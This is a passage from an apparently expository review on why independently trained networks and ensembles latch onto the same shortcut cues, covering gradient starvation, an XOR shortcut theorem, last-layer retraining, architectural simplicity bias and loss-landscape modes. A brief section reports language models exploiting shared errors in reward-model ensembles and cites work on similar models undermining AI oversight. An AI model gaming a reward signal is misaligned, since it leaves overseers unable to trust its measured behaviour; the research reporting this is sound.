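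$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^{T}$$

splits the data into features. The number $s_j$ on the diagonal of $S$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ records how much of it each example contains. The network's response to the features is $\mathbf{z} = U^{T}Y\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger leaves the fully trained network responding less to feature 2:

$$\frac{d z_2^{*}}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

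They prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength, under cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, when the examples mix the features slightly. Starvation requires the same examples to carry both features. If each example contained only one feature, the network's response to each feature would depend only on that feature's strength. Some examples could then be classified only by the weaker feature, and their gradients would keep updating the network until it learned that feature.

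The theorem applies to a network that is linear in its weights, and the features it describes are statistical directions that need not correspond to anything like colour or shape. The experiments use ordinary networks. One task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Over ten runs, ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Networks trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0% on the test, so if even one of the coloured runs had learned to rely on shape, the standard deviation would have been far above 0.8 points.

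However, this failure is partly due to the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues gave a quarter of the examples the wrong label, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while colour predicted about 85%. The best predictor for the training data therefore has to use colour.

Changing the loss tests the mechanism more directly. The team replaced the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. This discourages extreme confidence, so examples continue to supply gradient after the network can classify them by the easy cue. Test accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 68.4%. The network's answers on blank coloured images showed that it still learned colour, but it also learned shape and was much less confident in the colour.

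In another test, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell by about three points.

These results support the starvation account, since a change aimed at the gradient recovered a cue that the network would otherwise have neglected. The size of the gains is less certain, because the digit experiment used the test data to choose training settings for every method, and the photograph experiment tuned four settings in a modified version of the penalty. The penalty also depends on the examples differing from one another. In the two-weight model, every example contains the two cues in the same proportion, so the penalty would only make the weights stop sooner along the same path.

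### A theorem about nearly every seed

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a stronger result for a nonlinear network that trains in the ordinary way, with both layers learning at once. An input consists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

$$y = -x_1x_2,$$

which is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match. This is the exclusive-or, or XOR, function. Neither number predicts anything without the other. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in a share $1 - \lambda$ of the training examples, so a small $\lambda$ means a strong shortcut. The other $d - 3$ numbers are noise. XOR always gives the right label, while the shortcut is sometimes wrong but needs only a single threshold.

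The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a vector of incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $a$. At the start, $w$ points in a random direction with a small length $\theta$, and $a$ is randomly $+\theta$ or $-\theta$. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The proof follows the part of $w$ applied to the shortcut, $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$, and the part applied to the XOR signal, $w_{\mathrm{sig}}$, through three phases.

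A neuron helps to predict the label from the shortcut only if $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ has the same sign as $a$. With random starting weights, about half the neurons have the wrong sign, but training soon corrects them. A typical $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ starts at only about $\theta/\sqrt{d}$, because the length $\theta$ is spread over $d$ coordinates, while each step pushes it towards the right sign by an amount proportional to $\theta$. Every neuron's shortcut weight therefore has the right sign after a fraction of training that shrinks as $d$ grows. This removes the main difference between seeds that could have affected the choice of cue.

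Next, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The push on them is proportional to their own size plus $\theta$:

$$\big|w_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(t+1)}\big| - \big|w_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(t)}\big| \;\asymp\; \eta\big(|w_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(t)}| + \theta\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor. The XOR weights can compound at a similar rate, but the extra push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict nothing separately, a neuron moves towards XOR only to the extent that its random weights already lean that way. Nothing suppresses the XOR signal yet. The shortcut simply has an enormous head start, and by the end of this phase it determines the network's answer on almost every input.

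The last phase takes up most of training, and here starvation sets in. Examples where the shortcut is right have a large positive margin, which averages $\bar\gamma$, and examples where it is wrong have a negative margin of about the same size. Regrouping the terms of LaBonte and Muthukumar's equation gives

$$w_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(t+1)} - w_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(t)} \;\asymp\; \eta\, w_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(t)}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-\bar\gamma) - \lambda\,\sigma(\bar\gamma)\Big].$$

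The first term is the pull of the examples that the shortcut classifies correctly, and it shrinks as the margin grows. The second is the pull of the counterexamples, each of which has a weight close to 1 because the network misclassifies it with high confidence. If counterexamples are rare enough, the first term stays larger throughout, and the shortcut weights keep growing slowly. The growth rate of the XOR weights is multiplied by about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so they barely change.

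LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the network's accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and at most $d^{-C}$ on inputs where it disagrees, for some constant $C$. They chose that length of training because earlier work had shown that a similar network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no shortcut. The network could therefore have learned the intended feature in that time but did not.

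These results hold with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ over the random starting weights and batches, both of which the seed controls. The chance that they fail for at least one member of a five-network ensemble is therefore at most $5d^{-C}$, which is close to zero when $d$ is large. On an input where the two cues conflict, the members would almost certainly all give the shortcut's answer, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal their reliance on the shortcut.

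The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The share of counterexamples must shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so in the limit there are practically none. The starting weights must be small, the network wide enough and the batches large. The theorem covers a fixed length of training and does not rule out a later change. It also describes what happens as $d$ grows, so it doesn't give the failure rate for a network of any particular size.

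Networks trained in the ordinary way can agree just as closely. Teney and colleagues made pictures from four blocks, each taken from a different dataset and each predictive of the label. They trained 32 fully connected networks per experiment and repeated this five times, with several popular regularizers. Every network used only the block with the handwritten digit, and none scored above chance when tested on any other block.

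### When counterexamples are common enough to matter

The outcome may be different if $\lambda$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. The two terms in the equation for the shortcut weights balance when $\sigma(-\bar\gamma) = \lambda$, or equivalently when

$$\bar\gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

If one example in ten contradicts the shortcut, the shortcut weights stop growing at a margin of about 2.2. Beyond that margin, the counterexamples contribute more to the gradient than all the other examples combined, so the shortcut weights start to shrink. Predictions then become less confident, which reduces gradient starvation and gives the XOR weights another chance to grow.

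In simulations with $d = 100$, LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this happen once $\lambda$ was large enough. The shortcut weights rose and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons learned the XOR signal. The network never fully discarded the shortcut, but ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two cues. At the larger values of $\lambda$, it eventually classified every kind of example correctly.

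They also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the shortcut weight has settled at its balance point and the XOR weight grows from a small starting value $w_0$. With $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

$$\tau^{*} = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},$$

in units of the learning rate times the number of steps. For $w_0 = 0.001$ the wait is about 18 when 10% of examples are counterexamples, 84 when 1% are, and 571 when 0.1% are. Under these assumptions the network always learns the intended feature in the end, but a strong shortcut can delay it for far longer than anyone would train. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and they leave a proof for a full network open.

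Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, also found separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended feature. The shortcut's subnetwork retained large weights even after extended training when the correlation with the shortcut was strong, but those weights declined as the network learned the intended feature when the correlation was weak.

Batch size may also affect which cue wins. Li and colleagues argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset ends up training mainly the shortcut's subnetwork, while descent on small batches trains mainly the intended feature's. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. This seems to conflict with the XOR theorem, in which a network trained on batches learns the shortcut. But Li and colleagues assume that the two subnetworks have already formed,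 use squared error and study where training eventually settles, whereas the theorem covers training that starts from random weights and stops after a set time. In any case, batch size is part of the training pipeline, so all members of an ensemble share it.

### Is the neglected cue absent or only unused?

A network that always follows the shortcut might not detect the intended feature at all, or it might detect the feature but give it too little weight. The swap tests can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the network's output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the earlier layers separately in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The last layer of a typical classifier computes, for each label, a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. They froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small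 dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the new classifier is accurate where the old one failed, the earlier layers must already have contained the necessary information.

Their first test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the usual training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. The team trained networks with the background matching 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, then tested them on ordinary composites and on birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on its least accurate group.

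| Background matches the bird in training | Ordinary composites | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network trained without mismatched backgrounds scored below chance on its hardest group of composites, but it recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the background was removed. So it had features for birds, but the background outweighed them. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, though, and probably had some bird features before they were trained on the composites.

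The team therefore repeated the test on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, without pretraining. When the digit in the top half matched the label in every training picture, the networks again followed it completely. A new last layer could still recover the neglected cue with high accuracy when the bottom half showed a second digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training pictures, recovery was nearly as good as possible for all three versions. Even 1% of counterexamples seems to supply enough gradient for the network to learn the harder cue, as the starvation account would predict.

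Removing a cue is not always a fair test of whether the network has learned the other one. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network can treat a blank top half as evidence for the digit 1, which has fewer white pixels than 0, and so still rely on the shortcut after the digit is removed. Training a new last layer on balanced data avoids this problem.

In the two-weight model, a cue can be present in the hidden layer and still have almost no influence on the output. At margin 3 the second weight had grown from 0.01 to 0.11, but the cue's contribution was still negligible. If one copy of $u_2$ belongs to the hidden layer and the other to the last layer, the hidden layer passes on the second cue at about a ninth of its original size. A new last layer could restore it to full size with a weight of about 9. That weight would also amplify any noise in that part of the hidden layer by the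 same factor, so the cue is harder to recover when its hidden-layer weight is smaller.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse when recovery fails. Their theory compares the noise in the two features, meaning the part of the label that each feature cannot explain. A network learns the intended feature well only if that feature's noise is much smaller than the shortcut's. Otherwise, training can leave a pretrained network with worse features than it started with. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on realistic medical data. It could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to the shortcut.

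Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage from shortcuts. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, and let some blocks of layers learn from one kind of data while the rest learned from the other. The shortcuts were a digit printed in the corner of a photograph, the Waterbirds backgrounds, and a link between gender and hair colour. In pretrained networks of four designs, with the shortcut present in nearly every training image, letting only the last layer learn from clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors. The earlier blocks had mostly learned to encode the shortcut, while most of the forgetting of other features happened in the last layer. The rest of the damage was in earlier layers, so replacing the last layer can't repair it.

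Each of these experiments was repeated five times, and the runs were about equally vulnerable to the shortcut. On photographs with the printed digit, for example, the shortcut raised the average error of an 18-layer network from 4.3% to 25.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. This similarity alone doesn't prove that the runs went wrong on the same images.

Last-layer retraining needs data that separate the cues, and such data seem to be the main reason it works. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that it helps even when the held-out data come from the same unbalanced source as the training set. They found that retraining didn't help when the held-out data had exactly the same balance of groups as the training data. The successful variants had all made the groups more balanced, sometimes unintentionally.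 The experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the geometry of the learned features explained the gains.

Training on the original data therefore cannot make the last layer give more weight to the intended feature than to the shortcut, even when the earlier layers have learned both. A deep ensemble's disagreement depends only on its members' outputs, so it is the same whether the members never learned the intended feature or learned it but don't use it.

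## How shared architecture and pretraining narrow the choice

The members of an ensemble share an architecture as well as gradient descent, and many also start from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights from earlier training on other data. Either the architecture or the checkpoint could bias every member towards the same cue. To separate the architecture's influence from that of gradient descent, researchers have studied what networks with random weights compute.

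### The volume argument

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the settings are spread extremely unevenly, with simple functions taking up far more of weight space than complex ones. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function $f$. Suppose someone draws weights over and over and keeps only the draws that fit the training set $S$. A function that fits then turns up with probability

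$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. In the colour-and-shape example both rules fit, so $P(S)$ cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{P_B(\text{colour} \mid S)}{P_B(\text{shape} \mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{colour})}{P(\text{shape})}.$$

The data rule out functions that don't fit, but the relative probabilities of the remaining functions depend only on the architecture and on how the weights are drawn. If colour rules were a thousand times more probable than shape rules, five independent random searches would all find a colour rule about 99.5% of the time, even though none of them used gradient descent.

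The reason to expect such lopsided odds comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. Each increase of 10 in $a\tilde{K}$ lowers the bound by a factor of 1,024. The bound doesn't prove that an architecture is biased, only that any bias must favour simple functions.

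To test whether the bias exists, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions from those inputs to that output, and the network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in random draws, whereas if all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. All the frequent functions were simple, and the curve that best fits the counts puts the most common one at about one draw in 89.

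Going from random draws to trained networks requires assuming that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error close to uniformly. Valle Pérez and colleagues could check this only on the small network, using two variants of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero error. The results matched the assumption closely but with scatter, and they thought the question needed much more work.

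### Random search compared with training

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran the comparison on a larger scale. They trained a fully connected network to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times from new random weights. They identified each trained network by its predictions on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ different functions. Randomly drawn weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so for the random-weights side of the comparison they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that approximates very wide networks with random weights.

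Under both methods, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The 913 functions found in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. Results were similar with other optimizers and with convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the networks' bias and that the optimizer makes only second-order differences.

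That conclusion applies only partly to shortcuts. The trained networks misclassified about 1.9 of the 100 test images on average, and they misclassified some images much more often than others. If five images could go either way and the other 95 were certain, there would be only 32 possible functions, so a short list of functions isn't very surprising. The test digits also came from the same source as the training digits, so networks that relied on different cues could have given the same answers on nearly all of them.

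Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their "guess-and-check" method draws random weights until a draw classifies every training example correctly. The method is practical only for very small training sets, where it reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes later studies that disagreed about this result. Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check did worse than SGD with up to 32 training examples, and argued that the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation explains the earlier result. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and estimated how common different networks are with a method from molecular dynamics. In many of their models, typical networks with low training loss did at least as well on new data as carefully trained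 ones.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They used small networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, so the number of possible weight settings is finite, though far too large to list. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all the combinations equally often shows how many settings produce each one. For the simplest of three network designs, the table compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of network that fits the training set with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

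| Training images | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrinks as the training set grows, from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. But for a deeper network on digits, the gap widened again between 300 and 600 images. Networks with two-valued weights and 600 training images are also far from ordinary practice. Still, gradient descent added a good deal in every case, so it is hard to credit the architecture with everything.

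All of these experiments measured accuracy on data like the training data, where a shortcut works as well as the intended feature. Pakman and colleagues point out that "generalizing well" depends on the test data as well as the training set. They regard simplicity as the more basic explanation. If they are right, random search would favour a simple rule whether it was the intended feature or a shortcut.

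A cue can also dominate weight space through many small regions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that each low-loss region can be small as long as many of them generalise similarly. The volume argument is therefore compatible with different seeds reaching solutions that are far apart, and a measurement around single solutions, such as the one by Scimeca and colleagues, can't fully test it.

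### Components that change the bias

If the architecture sets the odds, changing it should change which functions random weights produce. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this by giving small untrained networks random weights and recording their outputs over a grid of inputs. One of their measures of complexity breaks the outputs into waves and takes the average frequency,

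$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde{f}(k)}{\sum_k \tilde{f}(k)},$$

where $\tilde{f}(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$.

The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed inputs, strongly affected how complex the networks' functions were. Nearly all networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computed simple functions regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, stopped large weights from increasing complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity.

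Teney and colleagues also built a network from sine waves with fixed frequencies, which gave it no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. They could reproduce the guess-and-check result with a different loss function, but not with this network, so the good solutions depended on an architecture that favours simple functions.

A further experiment tested whether the bias affects the choice of a shortcut. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a band of colour, and the network had to predict a number that matched both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. Before each activation function the team inserted a multiplier $\alpha$:

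$$x \leftarrow \phi\big(\alpha(Wx + b)\big).$$

With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, a larger $\alpha$ makes the untrained network's function more complex. The trained networks learned the colour more easily at small values of $\alpha$ and the digit best at intermediate values. At larger values, their accuracy on the digit fell again. So a change shared by every seed can alter which cue the networks learn.

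The multiplier probably has side effects on optimization, although Teney and colleagues describe it as free of them. Under plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to starting with weights $\alpha$ times larger and using a learning rate $\alpha^2$ times larger in that layer. Some of the effect may therefore come from training rather than from the architecture's bias. The result also may not extend to other data, since neither the activation function nor the scale of the initial weights mattered on the slab data.

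ReLU-like units, residual connections and layer normalisation are standard in current networks, so designs that look different can share much of this bias. Teney and colleagues found signs of it in GPT-2, an early language model. With random weights, the model generated fairly repetitive sequences, and the choice of activation function affected how repetitive they were.

### Why wider networks can agree more

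Width had no effect on the complexity of the untrained networks. It can, however, reduce the differences between seeds, as Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, show with a model they can analyse exactly. Its prediction is a weighted sum of $D$ random features:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x).$$

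The seed determines the numbers $\omega_i$, which stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta_i$, starting from zero. This resembles a network in which only the last layer learns. When there are more features than training examples, each member can fit the training set perfectly.

Dern and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the average of infinitely many such members makes exactly the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features, $h_\infty$. Each member scatters around $h_\infty$, and the scatter shrinks as $D$ grows. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance between members on an input $x$ is

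$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $r^2(x)$ measures how poorly they determine the answer at $x$. With 100 examples, increasing the number of features from 200 to 1,100 cuts the variance to about a tenth, and 10,100 features cut it to about a hundredth. Yet the training data are the same in each case and leave just as much open at $x$ as before.

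For more realistic features, the formula no longer holds, and the variance need not track $r^2(x)$. The variance still equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model, so it measures how much a prediction would change if the model were made wider. If $h_\infty$ follows the shortcut on some input, wide members will follow it too and will disagree little.

This model leaves out two things that could make members trained from different seeds differ. Its hidden features never change, so members can't learn different ones. Its trained weights start at zero, so the seed affects only the choice of features. The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues sampled also describes infinitely wide networks, but all the weights in those networks are random, and it still produces a range of functions.

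Experiments with ordinary networks support part of the theory. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network of similar design that was four times as wide. The two performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the images where they did better than a single ResNet-18 tended to be the same. The pattern also held on a second set of photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way. Averaging over seeds therefore seems to correct much the same mistakes as enlarging the network, and neither is likely to correct a shortcut that networks of every size tend to learn.

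### Varying the design and the training method

Changing the architecture doesn't always change a network's errors or its preferred cue, as Meding and colleagues and Scimeca and colleagues showed, but it does seem to affect the choice between texture and shape. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, followed shape more often than convolutional networks when the two cues conflicted, and made errors closer to people's. Architecture can also affect which layers encode a shortcut. In the pretrained networks that Tsoy and Konstantinov tested, the dataset and the model together explained 87% of the variation in which layers encoded the shortcut. These included convolutional networks and a transformer, which was also susceptible to shortcuts.

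Changing a network's training method or data may make models differ more than changing the seed does. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared image classifiers that differed in their settings, architecture, general training approach or dataset. The more two models' training differed, the less their errors overlapped. Combining two models that each scored about 76.5% on ImageNet raised accuracy to 83.4%. Such a gain requires each model to be right on many images that the other gets wrong. Both models may still have relied on shortcuts, since different shortcuts can produce different errors.

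### Starting from the same checkpoint

A shared checkpoint can make members agree more directly, by replacing their random starting weights with identical ones. In the two-weight example, the harder cue needed a starting weight above about 0.13 to win. If pretraining had left that weight at 0.2, every copy would favour the harder cue, whereas at 0.01 every copy would favour the easier one.

The copies agree in both cases because they start from the same checkpoint, not because of the new training data. Separate pretraining runs could leave the weight on different sides of 0.13, so an ensemble built from them might contain both solutions. In practice, fine-tuning (further training on the new task) usually adds a last layer with random weights and shuffles the data, so copies from one checkpoint still differ somewhat.

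*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compares ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Ensembles of separately pretrained members generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single reward models. But even separately pretrained members all shared some errors, and language models trained against the ensemble still exploited them.

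### Shared errors across language models

Language models from different developers often give the same wrong answers, even though they differ in much more than their seeds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

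Models with the same developer or architecture had more strongly correlated errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that corrects for the overlap expected from accuracy alone, and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

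Overlapping training data could produce this pattern, and so could the architectural biases that most language models share. Errors in the tests may also account for some of it. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors. Correlated errors on a leaderboard therefore don't by themselves show that the models rely on the same shortcut. Showing that would take questions that set one cue against another, as the cue-conflict images do for photographs.

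## Separate minima in the loss landscape need not mean different features

Networks trained from different seeds end up with very different weights, but they can still use the same features. A common explanation of why deep ensembles work is that each member finds a different solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the methods with the strongest uncertainty estimates are consistently those that explore several separate regions of low loss. If each region corresponded to a different way of classifying images, an ensemble would sample several features, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which every seed learned the same cue.

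### Valleys and ridges

Imagine a landscape in which each position is one setting of a network's weights and the height is the training loss. Training is like a ball rolling downhill from a starting point that the seed chooses, a picture that Yunis (2026) also uses in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. The valley where the ball comes to rest is a mode, or basin. If a ridge lies on the straight line between two such resting places, its height is the loss barrier:

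$$B(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big((1-t)\theta_1 + t\theta_2\big) - (1-t)\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) - t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\Big].$$

Two solutions are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero, so that blending their weights in any proportion does no harm.

A network's loss landscape has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so there may be a way around a ridge that blocks the straight line between two minima. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found curved low-loss paths between every pair of solutions they tried, a property called mode connectivity. Yunis argues that existing theory does not explain it.

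### How different are independently trained networks?

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether runs from different seeds produce different functions as well as different weights. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and on ImageNet. For any two networks, they measured the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors and the share of test images that received different labels:

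$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1^{\top}\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}, \qquad d_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n;\theta_1) \ne f(x_n;\theta_2)\big].$$

Checkpoints from a single run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Between runs, the weight vectors were almost at right angles and the predictions differed much more. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the checkpoints from each run formed a separate cluster. The starting weights contributed more to the differences between runs than the order of the data did.

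Every pair of runs disagreed by roughly the same amount. If some runs had relied on one cue and the rest on another, pairs that shared a cue should have agreed more often than pairs that didn't, provided the cues implied different labels for some of the test images. The disagreement rates show no sign of such a split, although ordinary test images are a weak test for one.

Fort and colleagues then compared independent runs with methods that use less compute by sampling weights around a single trained network. One moves the weights in random directions, and another switches off random units. Two others draw new weights from a bell curve fitted to the weights from the last steps of training, either separately for each weight or along the few directions in which the weights varied most. The samples were often far from the original network in weight space but made similar predictions.

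Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, so the team plotted accuracy against $d_{\text{diff}}$ divided by the error rate. They also worked out how much two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ and $C$ classes, the expected disagreement is

$$d_{\text{diff}} = (1-a^*)\,a + (1-a)\,a^* + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the last covers images that both get wrong in different ways. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, this comes to about 19% of images. Independent runs fell short of this limit, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the sampling methods, whose disagreement rose only as their accuracy fell. The gap widened on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

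The same ranking held for unfamiliar inputs. The team tested the 71% network on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and measured the divergence among five sets of predictions from each method. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for different points along one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two bell-curve methods. Independent runs also diverged most on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

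### What the disagreement supports

These results are good evidence that different seeds produce different functions, as measured by predictions on the chosen images. They also explain why averaging over seeds helps more than averaging over small changes to one network, but they don't establish which cues the networks used.

Two networks that both classify by colour will disagree on 20% of images if each misreads the colour in a different 10%. A perfect colour classifier and a perfect shape classifier will never disagree if they are tested on images where colour and shape always match. The first pair would be very different by Fort and colleagues' measure, and the second pair would be identical.

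The house numbers are also inconclusive, because they are more like the grey square than the red one. They lack familiar cues rather than containing two that conflict.

The error consistency of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues measured between seeds is compatible with Fort and colleagues' findings. If two networks had 90% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.7, one would be right and the other wrong on 5.4% of images. That is much less than the 18% expected if their errors were unrelated, but more than half of each network's 10% error rate.

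### One function, many settings of the weights

Distance between weights is even less informative than disagreement between predictions, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two hidden units swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes the same function as before. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) = \big(W_2P^{\top}\big)\,\sigma\big(PW_1x + Pb_1\big),$$

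where $\sigma$ is here the activation function and $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the corresponding identity for each layer of a deeper network.

A network with two ReLU units, incoming weights of 1 and −1, and outgoing weights of 1 computes $|x|$, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the units changes the weight vector from $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$. The two vectors are at right angles, much like the trained networks in Fort and colleagues' experiment, but both networks compute $|x|$. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input, so a barrier separates two networks that compute the same function.

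Reordering the units in a single layer of 100 can produce about $10^{158}$ such copies. Different seeds can reach different copies, as Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. If someone reorders the units before training and changes nothing else, training ends at the same solution with its units reordered. Both sets of starting weights were equally likely.

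Fort and colleagues recognised this problem. They used "mode" to mean a distinct function rather than a region of weight space, and told modes apart by their predictions. Their conclusion about predictions therefore still holds, but large distances or barriers between raw weights can't show that the functions differ.

### Lining up the hidden units

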